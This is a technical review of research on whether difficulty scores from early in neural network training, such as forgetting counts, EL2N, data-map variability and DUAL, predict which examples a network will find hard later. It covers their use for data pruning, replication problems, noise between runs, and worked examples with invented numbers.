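Forgetting counts also agreed well between runs. Across ten seeds, the average correlation between the counts of two runs was 0.892. (This is a Pearson correlation, which compares the counts themselves and not just their order.) When Toneva and colleagues split the ten runs into two groups of five and added up the counts within each group, the correlation rose to 0.976. A formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the correlation to expect between sums of $k$ measurements when single measurements correlate at $r$:

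$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.892$ and $k = 5$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.976, which matches the measured correlation. This is consistent with the formula's assumption that every run measures the same underlying difficulty plus independent noise.

Some forgetting would happen by chance even if the examples didn't differ. To estimate how much, Toneva and colleagues shuffled the network's real gradients and applied them as random updates. The network then forgot an example at most twice, and usually less than once, which is far too little to explain the ranking.

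### When the forgetting ranking settles

Toneva and colleagues compared the ranking of the CIFAR-10 examples after 200 epochs with the ranking at earlier points in training. They judged the rank correlation to be good from about epoch 25 and very stable from epoch 75. This comparison shows how well early scores predict the final values of the same score, not how well they predict the network's final training errors. There are probably very few such errors, since the network's test error was 3.99%.

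They also looked at the two ends of the ranking separately. By epoch 50, the ranking identified the examples that would be unforgettable at epoch 200 with high precision (few wrong picks) and high recall (few missed). By epoch 75, it did the same for the 17,000 most forgotten examples. For the unforgettable examples, high recall is easier to achieve, because an example that is never forgotten in 200 epochs cannot have been forgotten in the first 50, so it can only be missed if the network had not yet learned it. The high precision is more informative, since it means that few of the examples learned and never forgotten by epoch 50 were forgotten later.

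The training schedule may have helped the ranking settle, along with the built-in overlap between early and final counts. Toneva and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by 5 at epochs 60, 120 and 160. At a lower rate, each update disturbs less of what the network has learned, so forgetting presumably became rarer after epoch 60 and the order had less chance to change. If so, the 75-epoch figure depends on this schedule as much as on CIFAR-10, and the ranking might settle later in a run that kept the higher rate for longer.

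The epoch at which the network first gets an example right is available even sooner, but it is a much weaker guide. Its rank correlation with the number of forgetting events was 0.56, which squares to 0.31, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in the final forgetting ranks. The correlation isn't higher because the network got many examples right within their first three or four presentations and then forgot some of them. Examples learned late are fairly likely to be trouble, but learning an example early is only weak evidence that the network will retain it.

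### One checkpoint instead of a history

Toneva and colleagues used forgetting counts from complete training runs to shrink the training set. Removing the least forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2%. About 50% of permuted MNIST and 80% of MNIST could be removed without harming accuracy. Paul and colleagues asked how early such examples can be found, and whether finding them requires a training history at all.

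Paul and colleagues ran their main test with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They computed EL2N, the length of the error vector, at several points during the first 20 of 200 epochs. Each time, they kept the half of the photographs with the highest scores and trained new networks on it from random parameters, using different seeds from the scoring runs. Scores from only a few epochs into training were already enough to pick out a useful half. With scores from epoch 20, networks trained on half the photographs did slightly better on the test set than networks trained on all of them. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, they could remove about a quarter of the examples. They report in one place that this reduced accuracy by 1% and in another that it did not reduce accuracy.

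EL2N at epoch 20 uses a single checkpoint, so it shares no data with a score from late in training. This makes it worth knowing how closely it agrees with the forgetting count at epoch 200. Paul and colleagues compared three pairs of scores, and this pair agreed best. That is weak evidence of close agreement, however, because both of the other pairs included GraNd at initialisation, which proved useless for pruning.

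The pruned networks trained for as many steps as the others, so a network with half the photographs saw each one twice as often. The finding is that half the data is enough when the amount of training stays the same.

Paul and colleagues also tested three variants of the score that ignore the assigned label. One of them measures how confident the network is, based on how far its predicted probabilities are from being equal for all classes. None of the three did significantly better than random choice, either at initialisation or at epoch 20. The early score therefore seems to be useful because it measures disagreement between the network and the label.

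These results rely on scores averaged over ten runs. Networks trained on the half selected by EL2N at epoch 10 performed worse when the scores came from a single run, while averaging over more than ten to twenty runs added very little. People who have already tried several training settings may be able to get these scores with little extra computation, because scores averaged over nine networks with different step lengths and penalties on large parameters worked as well as scores from nine networks with the best settings. Scores from ResNet-18 also worked for VGG13, a network with a different design.

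The need for averaging is a bigger problem for prediction than for pruning. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual networks, which is useful when choosing data that many networks will train on. But someone predicting which photographs a particular network will get wrong at epoch 200 has only a single run to go on and also wants to know about that network's peculiarities, whereas the averaged score describes which examples are hard for a typical network.

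### The claim about untrained networks

Paul and colleagues claimed that GraNd could identify important examples before any training, but later withdrew the claim. It would have been remarkable, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the labels, and Paul and colleagues point out that GraNd should in theory not depend on the labels at that stage. GraNd would have had to measure a photograph's difficulty from the image alone, using a network with random parameters.

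Kirsch (2023), in *Does ‘Deep Learning on a Data Diet’ Reproduce?*, tried to repeat the experiments with an updated version of the original code and a new implementation in a different library. Neither reproduced the result at initialisation on CIFAR-10. The scores correlated strongly with the norm of the input, which is the overall size of a photograph's pixel values. Pruning by either measure did no better than pruning at random.

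Kirsch traced the discrepancy to Flax, the software library that Paul and colleagues had used. The 2021 version of Flax had a bug in the code that reloads saved checkpoints, which its developers fixed in April of that year. Presumably the networks that were supposed to be untrained had already been trained. Kirsch posted the findings on 26 March 2023, and Paul and colleagues posted their corrected version two days later.

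The replication did support the original study's claim that EL2N and GraNd scores from later epochs are useful for pruning. So the network has to learn something before its errors show which examples are hard, but on CIFAR-10 a few epochs are enough.

### Data maps from full and shortened runs

Swayamdipta and colleagues ran the best-known selection experiment on language. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande, a dataset in which the model chooses which of two nouns fills the blank in a sentence. Then they fine-tuned a new model on only the most ambiguous third of the training examples.

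On held-out WinoGrande questions, the new model scored 78.7%, against 79.7% for a model trained on all the data. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of the same skill with questions from a different source ("out of distribution"), it scored 87.6% against 86.0%. That test has fewer than 300 questions, so the gain amounts to four or five more right answers. The more solid finding is probably that leaving out two thirds of the data lowered the WinoGrande score by only one percentage point.

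This is an incomplete test of early signals, because the variability came from full runs. In an appendix, Swayamdipta and colleagues computed variability from shortened runs and found that it correlates with variability from full ones. This again compares a score with its own final value, and if the short run is simply the beginning of the long one, three epochs would already supply about half of the data behind that value. The result is useful for people who want to draw a data map with less training, but it is weak evidence that the first epoch or two of fine-tuning reveal which examples the model will struggle with later.

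### Why early uncertainty needs a correction

On image data, where runs are long, variability from early epochs can be misleading. Cho, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, drew data maps of ImageNet after 60 and after 90 epochs of a 90-epoch run, and found that the examples move along an arc. An example starts at the bottom left, where the network gives its label a low probability that hardly changes. As the network begins to learn the example, the probability rises and fluctuates, and the example moves to the right. Once the network has learned it, the fluctuations shrink and the example moves to the top left.

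The network learns easy examples first. At epoch 60, the examples with the highest variability are therefore relatively easy ones that it has almost finished learning, while many of those that will fluctuate most over the whole run are still at an earlier stage of learning. Ranking the examples by variability at this point picks the wrong ones.

Cho and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the variability by a measure of difficulty. Take a window of $J$ epochs starting at epoch $k$, and let $\bar p_k$ and $s_k$ be the mean and the standard deviation of the probability of the assigned label in that window. Their score, DUAL, is the average over all windows in the first $T$ epochs:

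$$\text{DUAL} = \frac{1}{T - J + 1} \sum_{k=1}^{T-J+1} (1 - \bar p_k)\, s_k$$

Suppose two photographs both have a standard deviation of 0.2 in some window, but the mean probability is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. They would rank equally by variability alone. Their contributions to DUAL are (1 − 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.04 and (1 − 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.14, so the photograph with the lower mean probability ranks higher.

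A small mathematical result supports the idea. Consider a linear classifier with two training examples, one of which lies close to the boundary between the classes and matters for where that boundary ends up. Early in training, the DUAL and variability scores both rank the other example higher, and later both rank the one near the boundary higher. Cho and colleagues prove that DUAL switches sooner than variability if the training steps are small enough. This setting is much simpler than training on ImageNet.

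In the experiments on CIFAR-10, Cho and colleagues computed DUAL from the first 30 of 200 epochs, with windows of ten epochs, in a single run. The comparison includes Dyn-Unc, a 2024 score that averages the variability over windows but leaves out the difficulty factor and uses all 200 epochs. A network that trained on the full dataset reached 95.30%. The other test accuracies, in per cent, were:

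| Examples chosen by | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 94.39 | 93.20 | 90.47 | 83.74 |
| Forgetting events | 95.48 | 94.94 | 89.55 | 46.64 |
| EL2N | 95.44 | 95.19 | 91.62 | 38.74 |
| Dyn-Unc | 95.49 | 95.35 | 91.78 | 59.67 |
| DUAL | 95.25 | 94.95 | 91.75 | 54.95 |
| DUAL with adjusted sampling | 95.51 | 95.23 | 93.04 | 87.09 |

With up to 70% of the training examples removed, DUAL scores from 30 epochs work about as well as Dyn-Unc scores from 200. This is better evidence for early ranking than the EL2N experiments in one respect, because DUAL doesn't require ten runs. Scoring takes 15% of the compute of a full run and training on half the data takes another 50%, so the whole procedure takes about 65% as much as ordinary training.

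When Cho and colleagues varied $T$, the number of epochs used to compute the DUAL score, from 20 to 200 on CIFAR-100, results were steady at small values and then got worse. They attribute the decline to the score's difficulty factor, which gives too much weight to the hardest examples when the record is long. They recommend 30 to 50 epochs. DUAL is designed for an incomplete record, so its success doesn't mean that early and late rankings are interchangeable.

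The last row of the table adds a sampling rule. It picks examples at random instead of keeping the top scorers, with probabilities that depend on the score and shift towards easy examples as the training set shrinks. At 90% removal the rule makes a large difference, but it also does so for the other scores. With the same rule, EL2N reaches 87.00% and forgetting events reach 85.67%. DUAL then leads EL2N by 0.09 points, well within the variation between runs.

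On ImageNet, a network trained on the full dataset reached 73.1% accuracy. With half the data removed, accuracy was 70.3% with random choice, 71.5% with DUAL, and 72.3% with DUAL and the sampling rule. But DUAL's score was computed from 60 of the 90 epochs, which is not early in training. Dyn-Unc used all 90 epochs and did worse than random choice at every level of pruning. Cho and colleagues think that 90 epochs were too few for it.

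### A cheaper model instead of fewer epochs

Using a small model to rank the examples also saves computation, as Toneva and colleagues showed with images. They removed 30% of CIFAR-10 according to the forgetting counts of ResNet-18, which took two hours to train. A larger network, which took eight hours, performed almost as well when trained on the remaining 70% as on all the data. Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) later applied the idea to data maps of text in *FTFT*.

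Du and colleagues' main task was natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The training data came from MultiNLI. The out-of-distribution test was AdversarialNLI, a set of questions that people wrote in three rounds to trick language models. Du and colleagues trained a reference model on all the training data to produce the data map, then fine-tuned the main model, DeBERTaV3-Large, on the most ambiguous third. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the total compute relative to fine-tuning the main model on all the data.

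| Reference model | Cost | MultiNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all data) | 100 | 91.15 | 59.90 | 45.10 | 42.08 |
| DeBERTaV3-Large | 200 | 90.92 | 59.02 | 46.08 | 41.85 |
| DeBERTaV3-Small | 114 | 90.77 | 60.10 | 46.23 | 41.46 |
| DeBERTaV3-Small, early stopping | 52 | 90.74 | 59.38 | 45.80 | 42.38 |
| BERT-Large | 213 | 89.37 | 62.00 | 48.60 | 44.73 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 105 | 90.84 | 50.68 | 39.92 | 37.10 |
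| TinyBERT | 101 | 89.26 | 42.47 | 34.38 | 33.56 |

Selecting data for the large version of DeBERTaV3 worked as well with the small version as with the large one. The ambiguous examples were also largely the same for both sizes, with only slightly less overlap than between models of the same size with different seeds. The ranking therefore seems to transfer between models, much as it does for images.

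FTFT, the full method, combines a small reference model with early stopping of the main model, which trains for less than a third of the usual number of steps. The data map comes from a complete run of the reference model, so the method offers no evidence that a few epochs are enough to draw one. Du and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness. With the reference model that needs the least compute, though, accuracy differs from ordinary fine-tuning by −0.5, +0.7 and +0.3 points over the three rounds, while repeated runs varied by 1 to 2.5 points. I would read these results as the same accuracy for half the compute. The gains with BERT-Large look more convincing, but they require more than twice as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

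ELECTRA-Small and TinyBERT, at the bottom of the table, are weak models, and the examples selected with them hurt the main model badly on AdversarialNLI but hardly affect it on MultiNLI. For each reference model, Du and colleagues compared the tenth of the examples with the lowest confidence to the rest. In the stronger models, the typical example from the rest had a high probability from the first epoch, and probabilities for the hard tenth rose slowly afterwards. In the weak models, probabilities rose slowly for the rest and stayed near zero to the end for the hard tenth. Slowly rising probabilities produce high variability, so the weak models' "ambiguous" examples were really easy ones.

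This is the same mistake that Cho and colleagues found at epoch 60 on ImageNet. A weak model at the end of training and a strong one in the middle have both learned only part of the data, and the examples with the highest variability are at the edge of what they have learned. A low number of easy examples, meaning those in neither the ambiguous nor the hard-to-learn group, is a warning sign. When Du and colleagues set each of those groups at half the dataset, about 47% of the examples were easy for DeBERTaV3-Base and less than 20% were easy for TinyBERT.

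### Pruning without predicting failures

Suppose a score perfectly divides a dataset into an easier and a harder half but orders the examples within each half at random. Discarding the easier half would leave the same training set as a perfect ranking would, and so give the same test accuracy. But the score couldn't be used to tell which examples in the harder half the network will get wrong. On CIFAR-10, good networks misclassify about one held-out photograph in twenty, so even if all the failures were in the harder half, they would make up only about a tenth of it. The score would still have a rank correlation of 0.75 with the perfect ranking, so even a fairly high correlation doesn't show that a score can predict failures.

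Removing easy examples mainly tests the easy end of the ranking, and there is good reason to expect it to work. Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained a network on the two groups in turn, 20 epochs at a time. While the network trained only on the forgettable photographs, it lost very little accuracy on the unforgettable ones, but it lost much more in the opposite case. The network evidently learns most of what it needs for the unforgettable photographs from the forgettable ones, which is why one can leave the unforgettable ones out. Paul and colleagues found that training settles the network's solution for low-scoring examples sooner than for high-scoring ones, which also suggests that the early signal is most dependable where failures are rare.

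Pruning at moderate levels also does little to separate good difficulty scores from bad ones. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, discarding half of CIFAR-10 at random lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, so a perfect score could beat a worthless one by only about two points. At extreme levels the differences are much larger, but they depend largely on the selection rule. With 90% of CIFAR-10 removed, EL2N gave 38.74% accuracy when Cho and colleagues kept the highest-scoring examples and 87.00% when they used their sampling rule. The ranking was the same in both cases, so the 48-point gap can't measure how well EL2N identifies difficult examples.

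Difficulty and usefulness for training also differ at the top of the ranking. Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N at epoch 10 and trained networks on a window of 40% of the examples, sliding it from the easy end to the hard end. Accuracy rose as the window moved toward harder examples, but the best window left out the 500 or so highest-scoring images. When a tenth of the data had random labels, the best window left out more of them. These highest-scoring images may well be the ones that networks are most likely to get wrong, but a score that ranked them lower would have worked better for pruning.

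One analysis by Paul and colleagues comes closer to a test of held-out errors. They compared memorisation scores for 1,015 CIFAR-100 examples with EL2N scores at epoch 20, and the two did not appear to be correlated. A sample of that size could miss a relationship that holds across the whole dataset, but on these examples EL2N, which works well for pruning, did not identify the ones a network gets right only by memorising them.

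## Where early rankings fail

An early ranking can fail because the network is too small, the scores are noisy, the data contain no common pattern to learn, or the difficulty of the examples changes during training. Zhou, Wang and Bilmes (2020) encountered more than one of these problems in *Curriculum Learning by Dynamic Instance Hardness*, although their experiments otherwise support early ranking. They wanted networks to spend more training time on hard examples, so they needed a score that was available during training and stable from one epoch to the next.

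### A running average of difficulty

Their score, dynamic instance hardness, is a running average. Let $a_t(i)$ measure how hard example $i$ is at step $t$. Zhou and colleagues used three such measures: the loss, the change in the loss since the previous step, and the prediction flip, which is 1 if the prediction has changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right and 0 otherwise. Whenever the network trains on example $i$, its score $r$ changes to

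$$r_{t+1}(i) = \gamma\, a_t(i) + (1 - \gamma)\, r_t(i)$$

The other examples keep their old scores. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old measurements lose weight. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a score of 0.5, a flip raises the score to 0.55, and a step without a flip lowers it to 0.45.

Zhou and colleagues trained a wide residual network, with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. At epochs 10, 40 and 210 they ranked the photographs by average number of flips and divided them into the highest 10,000, the lowest 10,000 and the 30,000 in between. The groups from epoch 40 still behaved differently at epoch 210. Photographs in the lowest group kept a small loss and hardly ever flipped, while the losses of those in the highest group rose and fell with the learning rate, which the schedule repeatedly lowered and reset. The same was not true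 of the groups from epoch 10, and Zhou and colleagues call that partition a failure.

The later losses are better evidence than a comparison of early and late running averages, because a score from epoch 40 doesn't include them. Zhou and colleagues also compared running averages and found that the 10,000 hardest photographs were almost the same at checks 15 epochs apart, but a running average rarely changes much in 15 epochs. However, the losses describe whole groups and don't show which of the 10,000 high-scoring photographs the network still got wrong at the end.

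Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure at epoch 10 to too few measurements. Counting flips also works poorly that early because, like counting forgetting events, it misses photographs the network has got wrong every time. Some of the hardest photographs therefore probably ended up in the easy group.

### A small network and random labels

The ranking took much longer to become useful in a network with only three convolutional layers. With the same training settings, memorable and forgettable photographs became clearly distinct only after about epoch 140, nearly halfway through the run. The epoch is approximate because Zhou and colleagues grouped the photographs at epochs 10, 40, 140 and 210.

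They leave the explanation open, but limited capacity is the most obvious candidate. In a small network, a training step that improves the prediction for one photograph is more likely to worsen the prediction for another, so even fairly easy photographs may keep switching between right and wrong for a long time. The training settings could also be responsible, since they were the same as for a far larger network. Whatever the cause, ranking examples with a small network may save less computation than hoped, because this one needed more than three times as many epochs as the large one.

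In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced all the labels with random ones and retrained the wide network. Scores from epochs 10, 40 and 60 reflected which photographs had flipped so far but did not predict which would flip later. Photographs with few flips could have a large, steady loss, meaning the network had not learned them yet, though it memorised them later.

This failure comes from the data rather than the network's capacity, because the same network produced a stable ranking with the true labels. When labels are random, learning one photograph doesn't help the network learn any other, so little makes one photograph reliably easier than another. Hacohen and colleagues likewise found that each network memorises random labels in its own order. When only 40% of the photographs had random labels, the groups from epoch 40 remained distinct.

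### Hard examples stay unsettled for longer

Even when an early score correctly identifies the hard examples, how the network will fit them may not yet be determined. Paul and colleagues tested this by training a network to an early epoch, copying it, and training both networks to the end with different random batches.

By then both networks fit nearly all their training examples, so comparing their answers on those examples would show little. Paul and colleagues instead mixed the parameters of the two networks. For final parameters $w$ and $w'$ and a set of examples $S$, the error barrier is

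$$\text{err}(w, w'; S) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big[ R_S(\alpha w + (1-\alpha) w') - \alpha R_S(w) - (1-\alpha) R_S(w') \big]$$

where $R_S$ is the fraction of $S$ that a network gets wrong. If both networks get every example in $S$ right, but a network with parameters halfway between them gets 60% wrong, the barrier is at least 0.6. A barrier near zero means that one can move in a straight line from one network to the other without the error rising, so the two have found essentially the same solution for those examples.

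Paul and colleagues measured the barrier for the 1,000 training examples with the lowest EL2N scores at epoch 10, the 1,000 with the highest, and 1,000 random ones. They made the copies at various points in the first 20 epochs. The barrier for low-scoring examples fell close to zero when the copies were made after very few epochs, but it stayed high for much longer for high-scoring examples. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and CINIC-10, which is larger than CIFAR-10 but has the same ten classes.

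Ten epochs were therefore enough to tell which examples were hard, but how the network would fit them still depended on the order of later batches. This dependence limits any forecast, even one from a good score. Suppose we train many copies of a network from epoch 10 to the end, each with a different batch order, and half of them misclassify a certain new photograph. Nothing computed from the network at epoch 10 could then predict a single copy's answer better than a coin toss. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because a high barrier describes only the mixed network, and the two original networks may still give the same answers.

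Paul and colleagues also measured how fast the influence of training examples on one another was changing. They took groups of 100 photographs with similar EL2N scores and computed the products of their gradients, which determine how far training on one photograph moves the prediction for another. From one epoch to the next, these products changed more for photographs with higher scores, at both epochs 10 and 20. The influence of other examples on a hard photograph is therefore still changing when researchers compute its score. This makes forecasting harder, and averaging the scores more carefully would not solve the problem.

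*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studies how small changes to a network's initial parameters grow during training, and links this to earlier findings that training is unstable at first and then becomes stable. Lower learning rates, larger batches and a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start make training more stable. These settings therefore probably also affect how early one can forecast which samples a model will fail on.

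### Noise between runs

A single run may also measure difficulty badly. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared the difficulty scores across runs. Most kinds of score varied more from run to run for hard photographs than for easy ones. Noise is most harmful there, because one would look for future failures among the hard photographs. The scores of hard photographs are also further apart, which helps to keep them in order, but Kwok and colleagues still found that every kind of score ranked most photographs inconsistently.

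Rankings still varied when Kwok and colleagues averaged each photograph's score over five runs. Between two sets of five runs, the median photograph moved 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3–10% of the dataset), depending on which difficulty score they used. When they used the averages to split the dataset into an easier and a harder half, 5–20% of the photographs changed halves between the two sets.

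How much averaging can help depends on how noisy a single run is. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define a score's reliability as the share of the differences between examples that would reappear with a new random seed. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the examples' long-run average scores and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in one run, the reliability of a single run is

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

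Suppose that noise makes up 45% of the variance of some score at epoch 10, so that the reliability of one run is 0.55. Averaging over $K$ runs divides the noise variance by $K$ and raises the reliability to $\rho_K$, as given by the Spearman–Brown formula. If the noise is independent between runs, the correlation between such an average and the score from one further run should be $\sqrt{\rho_K \rho_1}$. For this made-up score, the formulas give:

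| Runs averaged | Training needed | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one further run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 epochs | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 20 epochs | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 50 epochs | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 100 epochs | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 200 epochs | 0.96 | 0.73 |

In this example, going beyond ten runs adds little reliability, in line with what Paul and colleagues found for pruning. Averaging helps identify which examples are hard in general. It helps much less with one particular run, because even an average over infinitely many runs would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$ with that run's own scores. Averaging also requires repeated training, and very large models may be too expensive to train even twice.

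Combining scores from many epochs of one run also reduces noise, and it takes less compute than averaging over several runs. Cho and colleagues compared scores from individual runs with averages over five runs. Scores that combine many epochs, including their own DUAL score at epoch 30, agreed with their averages better than EL2N did, which uses a single checkpoint. Combining different kinds of score is less useful. Kwok and colleagues found that one shared component accounted for about 85% of the variation in eleven or so scores, but rankings by that component were about as unstable as rankings by a typical single score.

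Some of this variation is useful for forecasting a particular run. If a network does unusually badly on a photograph at epoch 10, it may keep doing so. Li and Ni compared EL2N with Dyn-Unc, the averaged variability score, and found that the two scores' deviations from each example's long-run average had a correlation of 0.28 when both scores came from the same run. Kwok and colleagues also found that closely related scores, such as EL2N and GraNd, share some of their run-to-run variation. A run seems to have peculiarities that show up in more than one score, but neither result shows how long they last, because EL2N and GraNd came from the same checkpoint and Dyn-Unc may cover some of the same epochs as EL2N.

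Noise can also make two scores look less alike than they are. Across all 50,000 training examples of CIFAR-100, EL2N and Dyn-Unc scores from different runs had a correlation of 0.64, which rose to 0.88 after Li and Ni corrected for noise. The two scores therefore seem to measure much the same kind of difficulty. Within single classes of about 500 examples, however, some reliabilities estimated from two runs were close to zero. The usual correction divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and in 70 of the 100 classes it gave impossible correlations above 1. Two runs are evidently too few to be sure which examples within a class are hard.

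For language models trained with reinforcement learning, measurements of example difficulty are noisy even at a fixed checkpoint. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that sampling new answers from the same checkpoint reproduced roughly three quarters or more of the apparent disagreement between seeds.

### Networks of different designs

A ranking that is reliable for one kind of network may be wrong for another. Kwok and colleagues trained wider, deeper, narrower and shallower versions of ResNet and VGG, two families of image networks, 20 times each. For many photographs, the average score differed between two designs by more than chance would explain. With most scores, the eight photographs most sensitive to design were enough to tell without error whether a new run came from VGG-16 or ResNet-20. These photographs also looked harder than the ones whose scores stayed the same.

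Capacity explains only a little of this. Designs that differed more in size showed slightly clearer differences in difficulty, but many pairs of similar size also disagreed. With 20 runs per design, the test can also detect shifts too small to matter in practice.

These findings don't contradict the successful use of ResNet-18 scores to prune data for VGG13, since pruning needs only a rough division of the dataset. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) also found that models often agree even when they differ in architecture, optimiser, learning rate and starting parameters. For nearly 60% of ImageNet images, either every model tested was right or every model was wrong. Almost any competent network would do as a guide to those images, so the choice of network matters mainly for the rest.

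### Data maps of medical questions

On WinoGrande, training on only the most ambiguous third of the data lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Wenderoth tried the same method on multiple-choice questions from medical exams in *Diagnosing Medical Datasets with Training Dynamics* (2024) and found no benefit. Wenderoth calls the dataset MedQA, but its reported sources and sizes match those of MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Wenderoth fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for up to 20 epochs on 182,822 four-option questions, then tested it on further questions from the dataset and on 59 questions from a British exam for general practitioners.

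| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on the medical dataset | Right answers on the British exam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.69% | 15 of 59 |
| All the data | 36.07% | 18 of 59 |
| A random third | 33.38% | 12 of 59 |
| The most ambiguous third | 33.02% | 13 of 59 |

The models trained on the ambiguous third and on a random third of the data differ by about 22 answers out of 6,150 on the medical dataset and by one answer on the British exam. Wenderoth trained only one model for each result, so these differences could easily be due to chance. A manual check of the 100 hardest-to-learn questions found no wrong labels, though official exam questions probably contain few.

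The learning curves suggest that the method failed because RoBERTa was badly overfitted by the time the questions had spread out on the data map. It was memorising answers without learning much medicine. Training accuracy climbed to 87.7% by epoch 20, but validation accuracy rose only until about epoch 5, then fluctuated and never passed 36%. After five epochs, the questions were still crowded together on the map.

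This is similar to what happened with random labels. The answers to medical questions are not arbitrary, but they may as well be for a model that lacks the knowledge to connect one question with another. The problem comes from the combination of data and model, and a more capable model might solve it, but longer training would not. Wenderoth thought that computing data maps with large language models would take too much compute, but Pandia and colleagues have since done it.

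The replication tested whether ambiguous examples make good training data, so it is only indirect evidence about predicting errors. It does suggest checking, before trusting an early ranking, whether accuracy on held-out examples is still improving over the epochs that the scores come from.

### Difficulty that changes during training

Researchers often say that difficulty changes during training, which can mean either that all the examples become easier or that their order changes. Only a change in order makes an early ranking less accurate. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, scores fell over time for both easy and hard photographs, but the groups from epoch 40 stayed separate.

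Such general shifts can be large. *Your Pretrained Model Tells the Difficulty Itself* (2025) tracks difficulty scores over five epochs of fine-tuning BERT, an older language model. When BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative, the number of easy examples rose sharply after one epoch. With five grades of sentiment instead of two, the number of relatively difficult examples rose, which may be partly an effect of how the score works. These counts show how the whole distribution moved, but not whether individual examples changed rank.

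Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, argue that the difficulty of individual examples changes too. They trained image classifiers on artificial pictures. Whenever accuracy on real validation images stopped improving, an image generator produced new pictures that the classifier was unsure about. When they tested earlier versions of the classifier on the new pictures it got wrong, the earlier versions made fewer errors.

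Selection alone could produce this result. Suppose a classifier gets each picture in a set wrong at a random 30% of checkpoints, and the pictures never become harder or easier. If researchers select the pictures it gets wrong at the latest checkpoint, the error rate on those pictures is 100% there by construction, but about 30% at any earlier checkpoint. To show a real change, they would have to select the pictures at one checkpoint and compare the error rates at two others.

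Early in training, many of the school buses that the generator produced for the classifier had unusual colours or were in shades of grey. Later ones had unusual shapes or viewpoints. The classifier seems to have learned to handle odd colours first, after which other pictures became the hard ones. This evidence covers only one class of artificial pictures, but it fits the broader evidence that networks learn simple features before complex ones.

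The clearest evidence that examples change rank is the arc that Cho and colleagues found on their data maps of ImageNet. Easy photographs reach their highest variability before hard ones do, so the ranking by variability can change even if the network learns the photographs in exactly the order predicted at the start.

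## How the number of epochs changes what counts as hard

A simple example with invented numbers shows why photographs move along an arc on the ImageNet data maps, and why the same thing happens in short runs.

### Four examples over 100 epochs

Suppose a network that sorts examples into two classes gives the assigned labels of four training examples these probabilities:

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 6 |
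|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

With two classes, an answer is right when the assigned label has a probability above 0.5. The network gets A right from the start and learns B at epoch 4. It gets C right only in odd epochs and never gets D right.

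Now let the run continue to epoch 100. A and B stay at 0.99, and C repeats its six values over and over. D stays at 0.10 until epoch 50, when the network memorises it, and has a probability of 0.99 from then on. The table gives confidence and then variability, computed over records of different lengths:

| Example | 2 epochs | 6 epochs | 20 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88, 0.08 | 0.95, 0.07 | 0.98, 0.04 | 0.99, 0.02 |
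| B | 0.13, 0.03 | 0.49, 0.33 | 0.84, 0.29 | 0.96, 0.14 |
| C | 0.43, 0.13 | 0.51, 0.14 | 0.50, 0.14 | 0.51, 0.14 |
| D | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.02 | 0.09, 0.02 | 0.54, 0.45 |

After two epochs, B looks about as hard to learn as D. After six, it looks more ambiguous than C, although B has no forgetting events and C has three. With more training, B moves towards the easy-to-learn corner. D is a typical hard-to-learn example for 50 epochs, then ends up as the most ambiguous of the four.

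C is the only example the network still gets wrong at epoch 100. It has 50 forgetting events by then, but its variability is the same as B's to two decimal places. Someone using variability to find training errors would pick D first, even though the network has got D right for the last 50 epochs.

The order of the four examples by confidence after two epochs has a rank correlation of 1 with the order after six, but only 0.4 with the order after 100. For variability, the corresponding correlations are 0.4 and −0.8. Four invented examples cannot show how common such reversals are, but they do show that a claim that early scores predict final scores needs to specify when the run ends.

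### Late learning looks like indecision

The reason for D's high variability is easy to work out. Suppose an example's probability stays at $a$ for a fraction $f$ of the epochs, then jumps to $b$ and stays there. Its confidence and variability are

$$\mu = b - f(b-a) \qquad\qquad \sigma = (b-a)\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

The square root is largest when $f$ is one half. So among examples that make the same jump, the most "ambiguous" is the one the network learns exactly halfway through the record, which is after epoch 3 in a six-epoch run and after epoch 100 in a 200-epoch run.

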